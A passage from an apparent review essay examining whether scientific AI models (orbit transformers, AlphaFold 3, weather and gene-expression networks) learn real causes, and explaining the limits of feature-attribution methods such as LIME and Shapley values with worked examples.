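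The comparison favors the oracle, which was given masses and velocities that the transformer had to infer from positions. A formula search also returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned transformer did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it followed five other laws.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet in each of five solar systems. They included the true force at 10 of 450 points, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most predictions for the remaining points were poor, even though the models' training text contained plenty of physics. The experiment was small, and newer models might do better.

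A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests that a network may instead learn only enough about the board to determine which moves are legal, which is all it needs to predict the next move. A transformer trained on transcripts of games almost always chose legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The original training still helped with tasks that depend on the board, raising the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

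Two replies from 2026 dispute what the orbit experiment shows. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the experiment without changing the transformer's weights. Instead, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs. They partly blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism applies better to Vafa and colleagues' test on our own solar system, which has only one star, than to their test on thousands of systems whose stars varied in mass.

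In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, and added noise to the training inputs to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 (1 is perfect) and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

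The network given 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that fits Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues gave the other network two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the previous one. A scientist who doesn't know the law might guess that recent positions matter most, but she wouldn't know how many to include.

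Both replies rest on probes, and a successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that has the last two positions and correctly predicts the next one therefore contains almost everything a linear probe needs to reconstruct the components of the force, regardless of how the network made its prediction. Internò and colleagues derive a related result, an upper bound on the probe's error that shrinks with the network's prediction error. If accurate prediction is enough to make the probe work, the probe's success adds little to the evidence from the network's accuracy.

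Finding a quantity with a probe also does not show that the network uses it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy perfectly from the network's internal activity. They then replaced the activity that encoded the energy with the value from a different swing, but the predicted next state did not shift to match the new energy. The result was the same for the energy of an orbiting body. Liao and Cao point out that the network may store energy in several places, in which case overwriting one copy would understate how much the network uses it. Newton's equations also require force, but not energy, to find the next position, so repeating the swap with force would test the two replies more directly.

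### Molecules

AlphaFold 3 and other "co-folding" models predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position in about 81% of cases. When researchers specify the binding site, it does so in 93% of cases, compared with about 60% for a conventional program that estimates physical interactions.

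Chemists know a good deal about what holds a small molecule in a protein's binding site. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form between certain groups, and two atoms cannot occupy the same space. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) used this knowledge to disrupt the binding site of the protein CDK2, which normally holds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy. They made three different sets of changes to the 11 amino acids that touch ATP and had four co-folding models predict the structure after each. They also simulated the physical forces to estimate how often ATP would stay in place.

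| Change to the 11 amino acids | Probability that ATP stays bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP in the site |
| Replaced with glycine, which removes most contacts | 0.42 | All keep ATP in the site |
| Replaced with phenylalanine, which fills the space | 0.00 | Two keep ATP fully in the site; two move it but stay close |
| Replaced with amino acids of dissimilar size and polarity | 0.00 | All keep ATP in the site |

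The last two rows show failures, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine row does not really show a failure, since ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they may have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data. Three of the four models again kept the molecule nearly in place however the site was changed, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein.

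They also tested AlphaFold 3 alone on 285 complexes. Among its high-confidence predictions, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the site was spoiled, it still put the molecule in the old position in 42% to 52%. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the changes in many cases but far from all.

The results were more mixed when Masters and colleagues altered the molecule instead of the protein. They added methyl groups, which block hydrogen bonding, to glucose one at a time. In the simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the binding site gradually, while Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but by their own simulation it came too early.

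They plausibly attribute the failures to the models' inputs. Most co-folding models receive the protein's sequence along with related sequences and known structures from a database. Changing 11 amino acids in a long chain hardly affects which relatives the database search finds, so the network receives almost the same input as before. Those relatives are good evidence of where ATP binds in proteins that evolution has preserved, but not in a protein that a researcher has altered to prevent binding. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* similarly found that co-folding models' accuracy depends strongly on how closely a new complex resembles their training data.

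Older evidence also favours AlphaFold. In 2022 Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate shapes for a protein, some nearly right and some badly wrong, without the related sequences it normally uses. AlphaFold's confidence scores ranked the candidates by accuracy very well. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested that it had learned an approximate energy function, a rule that gives each shape an energy, with the lowest energy close to the protein's natural shape. On their account, AlphaFold uses the related sequences mainly to find where to search for that shape.

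Both results could be right. Roney and Ovchinnikov studied how natural protein chains fold, while Masters and colleagues tested newer models on how small molecules bind to damaged sites. A score learned from natural proteins could rank candidate shapes correctly without responding properly to a change in the forces. "Something like an energy function" may therefore be a summary of which shapes occur in nature rather than a causal account of folding.

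### Weather

AI weather models have done better on tests of known physics. Pangu-Weather, a network trained on decades of reconstructed global weather, uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours or a day ahead. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave it four textbook experiments that did not resemble its training data. They started from an averaged atmosphere, which never occurs on a real day, made one local change and watched its effects spread.

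Hakim and Masanam, for example, added a constant source of heat in the tropics. Theory predicts a specific pattern of winds near the heat and large waves that travel towards the poles, and Pangu-Weather produced both. When they disturbed the pressure alone, the winds adjusted within hours to balance it. A weak low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started above a certain strength, but not if they had removed the moisture from the air. Moist air supplies a hurricane's energy, so removing the moisture was an intervention on a known cause, and the network predicted its effect correctly.

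They conclude that the model encodes realistic physics, and recommend it as a quick way to try out ideas before running a computationally demanding physics-based model. They mostly tested whether the model's response has the right form, so it could still be wrong in other ways. In the same year, Selz and Craig found such an error. In the real atmosphere and in detailed physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow very quickly at first, which is known as the butterfly effect, but in Pangu-Weather they did not.

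Sun and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of the network FourCastNet, one of them on data with all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. That version forecast global weather about as accurately as the others, but it could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. Physics-based models can forecast such storms without examples because the same equations govern weak and strong storms.

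The training data for other versions lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that region, so the network could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024. GraphCast, another network, predicted the rainfall about a week ahead, although its training data contained nothing comparable for that region. Sun and colleagues attribute the success to similar events elsewhere in the training data and found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker ones.

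Models can mispredict a storm that behaves in a rare way, even if it is not unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but missed sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed the leading European physics-based forecasts, by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because they deliberately removed strong storms from the training data, while the newer models were trained on many of them.

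### Genes

A gene's expression is how much RNA a cell makes from it. It depends partly on nearby stretches of DNA, where proteins attach and raise or lower expression. Several neural networks predict expression from the DNA sequence, usually after training on the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. They learn by comparing thousands of different genes. A doctor usually wants to compare people with slightly different versions of the same gene instead.

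A model that predicts differences in expression between genes well may still fail to predict how a variant changes a gene's expression. Suppose gene A has an expression level of 100 and gene B has a level of 5, and a one-letter variant raises A to 110. A model that predicts 100 for A, 95 for A with the variant, and 5 for B makes predictions that correlate extremely well with the true levels across genes. But it gets the direction of the variant's effect wrong, so a doctor who relied on it would think the variant reduces expression.

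Two groups found this kind of mistake in 2023. Huang and colleagues, in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested four leading networks on existing DNA and gene expression data from 421 people. The networks explained little of the variation between people. When they predicted that a person's variants would change expression, they often got the direction wrong. Sasse, Ng and colleagues, in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, found the same problem in data from 839 people. They attributed it to the networks having only partly learned how short DNA patterns combine to control a gene.

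Comparing people's genomes is an imperfect substitute for an experiment, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to another. This makes it harder to identify the responsible variant, but it probably does not explain why the networks so often predict the wrong direction of effect.

One possible remedy is to train on many people's genomes. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) note in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* that the reference genome contains only one version of each gene, so training on it provides no examples of what a variant does. They fine-tuned a network on personal genomes paired with measured expression. Some of the researchers behind the 2023 finding also tried this in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*. Predictions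 improved for people outside the training data. But the network had identified individual variants that predict expression at particular genes, rather than general rules that carry over to other genes, so it had learned little more about how DNA controls expression.

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, reads up to a million letters of DNA at once. Its developers reported that it matched or beat earlier models on most of 26 tests of predicting what variants do, including whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression. They cautioned that they had not designed or validated it for predicting from a personal genome. In September 2026, Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues judged that problem far from solved for disease research in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*. They found that the high correlations reported for popular models come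 largely from predicting whether a gene is on or off. The models are worse at predicting the smaller changes among active genes that matter for disease.

Biologists can also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change gene activity directly and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Because these data come from interventions, researchers do not have to infer causes from observation alone. A model has to predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried yet.

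Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models on this task with methods that were deliberately crude. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks that developers had first trained on measurements from millions of cells. In one experiment biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, and tested them on the remaining pairs. One crude method simply added the two separate effects:

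change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

The additive method predicts the effect of activating two genes together by summing their separate effects. If activating A raises a third gene's expression by 1.0 and activating B lowers it by 0.4, the method predicts a rise of 0.6. None of the seven models did better overall. The additive method cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect is larger or smaller than that sum. Biologists would most like to learn about these interactions from such a model, but the deep models predicted them no better than a method that assumed no change.

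For genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used a linear model. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives its form as

X ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

X is the table of expression after each perturbation. G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. Training finds the weights W that connect them, and b is a constant that accounts for the average. This model does not represent the steps by which one gene affects another, but the deep models did not outperform it either.

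Part of the explanation may be that perturbed cells resemble one another. *Systema* compared three established deep-learning methods on ten datasets with a simple baseline, the average expression of all perturbed cells, and the baseline did about as well. The average gives the same prediction whichever single gene an experimenter changes, so it contains no information about what that gene does. Earlier claims of success sometimes used easier comparisons. When its developers introduced GEARS, one of the deep models, they compared its single-gene predictions with an assumption of no change, another deep model and a method that spreads effects through an estimated gene network.

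The negative result may not last. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, considers the question open. It lists several other benchmarks that agree with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, but also some recent ones that measure success differently and in which foundation models perform best. For example, a measure based on finding the few genes that respond most strongly could rank the models differently from one that averages the error over thousands of genes that hardly respond.

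### What separates the successes from the failures

Ordinary accuracy did not show which models would pass these tests. Sun and colleagues' networks forecast global weather about equally well whether or not they could forecast the strongest storms. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that represented forces.

In most of the failures, something other than the cause predicted the outcome just as well in the training data. An ellipse predicts a planet's path, a protein's relatives predict where ATP binds, and the average perturbed cell predicts most of what happens after a new perturbation. Learning the cause would not have improved the network's predictions on that data, and the error appeared only when researchers tested cases where the substitute no longer predicted the outcome. The missing storms are a different kind of failure.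 FourCastNet may have relied on the right variables, such as moisture and pressure, but not learned how they behave at strengths absent from its training data.

The best results came from weather models and from the transformer that was given only two positions. Both receive a fairly complete description of the present and predict a short step ahead. Over a few hours, the weather at one place depends mainly on conditions nearby, and few other things predict it equally well. The weather record contains a huge variety of conditions from around the world. In that situation, a network can hardly predict well without responding to the actual causes, at least within the range of its data. This explanation fits the cases here, but the cases are few and differ in many other ways.

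If it is right, someone studying a disease with unknown causes has little reason to be reassured. A retinal photograph shows the eye at one moment, long after whatever made it that way, and may not show the cause at all. Medical records have similar gaps and contain many correlates that a network could use instead of the cause.

The tests may make the models look worse than they are, since researchers often design them to find failures. A drug company rarely needs to know where ATP goes in a protein whose binding site researchers have destroyed. The tests also depend on knowledge that researchers lack in cases of structure opacity. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works only if the researcher can specify the right description of the world beforehand, and Masters and colleagues needed known chemistry to predict that ATP would leave the site.

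*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes from the orbit and gene experiments that the main obstacle to discovery is that models often fail to capture the mechanism, not that they are hard to interpret. That seems slightly too strong for the orbits, given the replies to Vafa and colleagues, but it fits the gene models well. If a network had learned only the average perturbed cell, a biologist could understand the network perfectly and still learn nothing about what any particular gene does.

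## What feature scores and simplified stand-in models explain

A scientist who wants to learn from an accurate but opaque model often starts by asking which inputs its predictions depend on. In fields including psychology, genetics, epidemiology and drug discovery, researchers have used the answers to draw conclusions about the world as well as the model (Vowels, 2022, *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*). With two popular methods, LIME and Shapley values, the user runs the model on altered inputs and records how the output changes, without needing access to the model's inner workings.

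### A simple model near one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, produces a surrogate model that imitates a complex model only in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The user supplies the model f, a case x such as an email, and a way of describing the case that people can read, such as a list of its words. The procedure has four steps:

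1. Make many altered copies of the email by deleting words at random.
2. Run f on each copy z and record the prediction.
3. Give each copy a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g, with a limited number of words, to the weighted predictions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

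L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the list of words left in z, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. L measures how poorly g approximates the original model near x. The output is a short list of words with positive or negative weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Any reader can tell that the word has nothing to do with religion, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that people use such prior knowledge to detect faults. If LIME highlighted a patch of the retina in a model that predicts a person's sex, no eye doctor could say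 whether the patch reflected a real difference between men's and women's eyes or was an irrelevant clue like "Posting".

LIME can also misdescribe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes each explanation uncertain.

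The explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a model's risk score is the number of degrees by which a patient's temperature differs from normal, f(x) = |x|, and one patient is 1 degree above normal. A version of LIME for numerical inputs draws the copies from a normal distribution centred on her temperature. With enough copies, the fitted slope for this same model and patient is 1.00 if the standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, 0.68 if it is 1 degree, and 0.26 if it is 3 degrees.

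### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a joint profit among the players who earned it. In machine learning the inputs take the place of the players, and the profit is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are available. With n inputs, the score of input i is

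φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Each term is the change in expected output when input i joins the others, and the weights average over all the orders in which the inputs could join. With 30 inputs there are about a billion sets, so software usually works with a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A missing input scores zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its score doesn't fall.

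However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem takes v as given and that the choice of v affects the scores. Most models can't run without a value for every input, so somebody has to decide how to fill in the missing ones. Lundberg and Lee defined v with one rule and approximated it with another to save computing time.

### Two sets of scores for one model

Suppose a model that predicts disease severity is given the levels of two proteins but uses only the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The levels are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model predicts 1. The average prediction is 0, so the two proteins' scores must add up to 1.

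One rule draws the missing level from the whole population, whatever the other level is, which breaks the correlation. The other preserves the correlation by drawing from people who match the patient on the known level. The rules give different results only when protein 1 is missing. Its average is 0 across the whole population but 0.8 among people with x₂ = 1.

| Available inputs | v, breaking the correlation | v, respecting it |
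|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, both weights in Shapley's formula are ½. Breaking the correlation gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Respecting it gives

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The scores therefore attribute 40% of the prediction to protein 2, even though the prediction does not depend on it. If the patient had x₂ = −1 instead, the scores would be 1.4 and −0.4.

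*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a similar example, with two yes-or-no inputs that always agree, to argue that only the first rule is right. It distinguishes a patient's true protein level from the number entered into the computer. The number causes the program's output, whatever the protein itself may cause. To find out what the number does, we have to change it and leave the other numbers alone, which is what breaking the correlation does. Researchers call the resulting scores "interventional", which can mislead because the intervention is on the program's input, not on the patient.

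Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that no single rule is always right. They think scores that break the correlation are true to the model, and scores that respect it are true to the data. In one test, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they replaced the highest-scoring inputs, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the inputs by scores that break the correlation. This makes sense because changing an input the model doesn't use can't affect its prediction.

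Their other test used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by scores that account for the correlation recovered more of the 40, because the Lasso had sometimes kept the wrong gene from a group and these scores gave some credit to the right one.

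Chen and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of score for biological discovery. The advice seems sensible for choosing which genes to test. But in their simulation, genes affect the drug response and never the reverse, and nothing hidden drives both. A biologist can't assume either under structure opacity. Chen and colleagues also got similar results, in seconds instead of hours, by breaking the correlation but using a kind of regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

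Neither pair of scores for the two proteins shows what causes the disease. Suppose f = x₁ is the best possible prediction of severity. At least three causal structures could have produced exactly the same data, much as three worlds fitted a single protein earlier:

| Causal structure | Effect on severity of raising protein 1 by 1 | Effect on severity of raising protein 2 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein 2 → protein 1 → disease | 1 | 0.8 |
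| Protein 2 ← protein 1 → disease | 1 | 0 |
| Disease → protein 1 → protein 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are the same in all three rows, either 1 and 0 or 0.6 and 0.4, because they depend only on the model and the distribution of its inputs, which don't change. The first pair matches the true effects in the second row by chance, and the second pair doesn't match the true effects in any row.

### What the scores establish about the model

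Feature scores can establish less than users tend to assume, even about the model itself. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline set of cases. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline case to the case in question.

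A feature's score does not show whether the output would rise or fall if that input rose slightly. Suppose a model has one input, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the patient's value is 0.5. The score is the model's prediction for her minus its average prediction. The model f(x) = 1.5x predicts 0.75 for her and 0 on average, so the score is 0.75. The model f(x) = −x² predicts −0.25 for her and −1 on average, so the score is again 0.75. But a small rise in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

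Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any complete and linear method, at any case. Their proof fixes the model's behaviour near the case in whatever way the user wants to detect, then bends the model further away until the score comes out at any chosen number. It follows that for any rule that infers behaviour from scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule reports "falling" with at least 90% probability for every falling model, it also does so for some rising model. Random guessing achieves the same trade-off.

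The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in this way. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, which is why the scores of 1 and 0 described f = x₁ correctly. The theorem also concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one input at a time and compared the results with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the model's plain slope sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat chance by much on images. The image tests may have been too harsh, since they treated each pixel as a separate input and people seldom need to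 know the effect of a single pixel.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain rules about who may join a trial had no effect on patients' survival. For questions like this, they recommend instead running the model many times with the input changed. They calculate, for example, that if a model's output varies smoothly enough, about 20,000 runs would detect whether it responds to a small change in ten pixels, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This method is dependable but slow, and it still shows only what the model does.

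### Missed causes and false ones

Correct feature scores can still mislead a scientist about causes. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases of nine variables from known equations. One variable, X, affects the outcome Y only through another, D. X has a large effect on Y, and their correlation is 0.92. But when Vowels used all eight other variables to predict Y, X was not among the three that scored highest for a neural network. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, assigned nearly all the importance to a variable that Y causes.

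A linear regression, which is not opaque because anyone can read its coefficients, also gave X a coefficient of about zero. The zero is correct as a description of prediction, because D transmits the whole effect of X, so X adds no information once D is known. Similarly, if smoking caused cancer only through tar in the lungs, adding smoking to a model with an exact measurement of the tar would not improve its predictions. When Vowels removed D and the effect of Y from the inputs, X became important to both the regression and the network. The score of a cause therefore depends on what else the researcher measured.

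To find candidates, Vowels recommends measuring how strongly each variable is associated with the outcome on its own, or using causal discovery algorithms. The first method would have recovered X, but it would also have selected a variable that X causes and that has no influence on Y, because that variable's correlation with Y is 0.91.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe the opposite error, in which a variable with no connection to the outcome gets a sizeable score. In their example, doctors test patients for diabetes by measuring blood glucose, but the patients have eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the equation

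glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Breakfast has nothing to do with who has diabetes. But suppose a patient's glucose is 130. With the standard deviations Martin and Haufe use, the probability of diabetes is 87% if she ate 40 grams of carbohydrate and 1% if she ate 80 grams, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. Shapley values that respect the correlations accordingly give carbohydrate a negative score. A careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

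### When the model is transparent

The best-known case of a readable model that misleads about causes comes from a project in the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues revisited in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One produced readable rules, and among them was the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model to the data. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs:

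log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model is accurate, and a doctor can look at every term. The term for asthma again lowered the risk.

Hospitals tended to send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients, even though asthma itself does not protect people from pneumonia. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of other patients die, and that intensive care lowers the death rate for asthmatic patients from 20% to 5%. If every asthmatic patient gets intensive care, the hospital's records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest. Predicting a lower risk of death for asthmatic patients is then accurate for as long as the hospital keeps treating asthma as an emergency. If the hospital used that prediction to send these patients home, many more of them would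 die.

Transparency was useful here because doctors could find the asthma term and Caruana and colleagues could remove it. But the curve only showed that predicted risk went down for patients with asthma. The doctors might not have questioned this if they hadn't expected asthma to be dangerous, and they could explain it only because they knew how hospitals treated asthma.

Suppose the same curve belongs to a newly discovered blood marker that nobody understands. The marker might protect patients, make them look ill so that they get better care, or be more common in younger people whose age the hospital recorded badly. The curve looks the same in each case. If doctors remove every surprising term, they will lose real discoveries along with the errors, but if they keep them all, they will keep misleading terms like the one for asthma. Errors that agree with what doctors expect are probably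 even harder to catch, since no one has a reason to question them.

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from learning from it. An auditor compares the model with facts or standards she already has, and distrusts it where they differ. A scientist who wants to learn from the model has to trust it beyond what she already knows. The paper argues that the audit should come first, and that the scientist should rely on the model only after several rounds of checking and improvement. The pneumonia case was an audit. Where nobody knows the causes, an auditor can still test the model's accuracy and look for leaked data, but she has no facts about the causes to check it against.

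### Questions that a model can answer about the phenomenon

Freiesleben and colleagues nevertheless think that scientists can learn about the world from a trained model. They start with a question about the phenomenon and ask whether scientists could answer it with a perfect predictor. If so, scientists can answer it approximately with a good predictor, and then need to estimate the error.

Their example is a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills among Portuguese pupils. She trains a network to predict each pupil's maths grade from everything in her data. A simple regression on the Portuguese grade alone has an average squared error of 16.0, and the network reduces it to 8.9. But no weight inside the network represents the relation she is interested in. So she asks what maths grade to expect given only a pupil's Portuguese grade, Xₚ. If m(X)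 is the perfect prediction from all the inputs, the answer is

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

Laura takes the pupils with a given Portuguese grade, runs the network on each of them and averages the predictions. The resulting curve has some error because her network differs from the perfect predictor and because she has only a finite sample of pupils to average over. She can estimate both errors by repeating the work on resampled data, and draw a confidence band around the curve. The band is narrow for grades between 8 and 17 out of 20. Few pupils have grades outside that range, so the curve could be far off there. The band also depends on the assumption that the training method finds the perfect predictor on average, which she can't test.

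By the same method, a scientist can ask how much worse the predictions would be without a certain input, or under what realistic conditions to expect a certain outcome. A scientist can also ask for each protein's fair share in predicting severity, which the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give. Freiesleben and colleagues insist on realistic inputs, since a model's output for a combination that never occurs isn't evidence about the world, so they favour rules that preserve the correlations.

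This improves on simply reading scores off a model because the scientist learns which question she has answered and how precisely. All of the answers concern associations, however, and Freiesleben and colleagues state that such methods do not generally give causal insight. They list some exceptions, one of which applies when the inputs don't affect each other or share causes, and they cause the outcome rather than the reverse. Another requires training on experimental as well as observational data, so that the model predicts accurately under interventions.

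The smokers example illustrates the most useful exception. A good model with both smoking and coughing as inputs predicts a 10% risk of cancer for smokers and 1% for nonsmokers, whether or not they cough. Averaging its predictions over the people who don't cough gives 2.8%, which reflects the association between coughing and cancer. Setting coughing to "no" for everybody and averaging over the whole population gives 5.5%, the true risk if every cough were suppressed. This second average gives the causal answer because it breaks the correlation between smoking and coughing.

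It does so when the inputs meet the backdoor criterion, which means that the other inputs block every non-causal path between the variable and the outcome, and none of them is an effect of the variable. Smoking blocks the only such path here. If nobody had recorded smoking, both averages would be 2.8%, and nothing in the model would show that one of them was wrong. The calculation takes a few seconds once somebody knows the confounders, but under structure opacity people usually don't know them.

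### Methods that start from causal knowledge

Some methods take this knowledge as an explicit input. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values change the Shapley formula so that the other inputs enter by intervention instead of observation. The contribution of an input Xⱼ in the context of a set S becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

In the diabetes example, setting a patient's glucose from outside removes the link between glucose and breakfast. Breakfast then carries no information about diabetes, so its score is zero. To compute the score, the user needs the causal diagram of all the variables, and there must be no hidden confounders. Even then, a positive score does not mean that a feature is a cause. Glucose is a consequence of diabetes, but it keeps its positive score because Martin and Haufe still treat Xⱼ, the feature being scored, as an observation.

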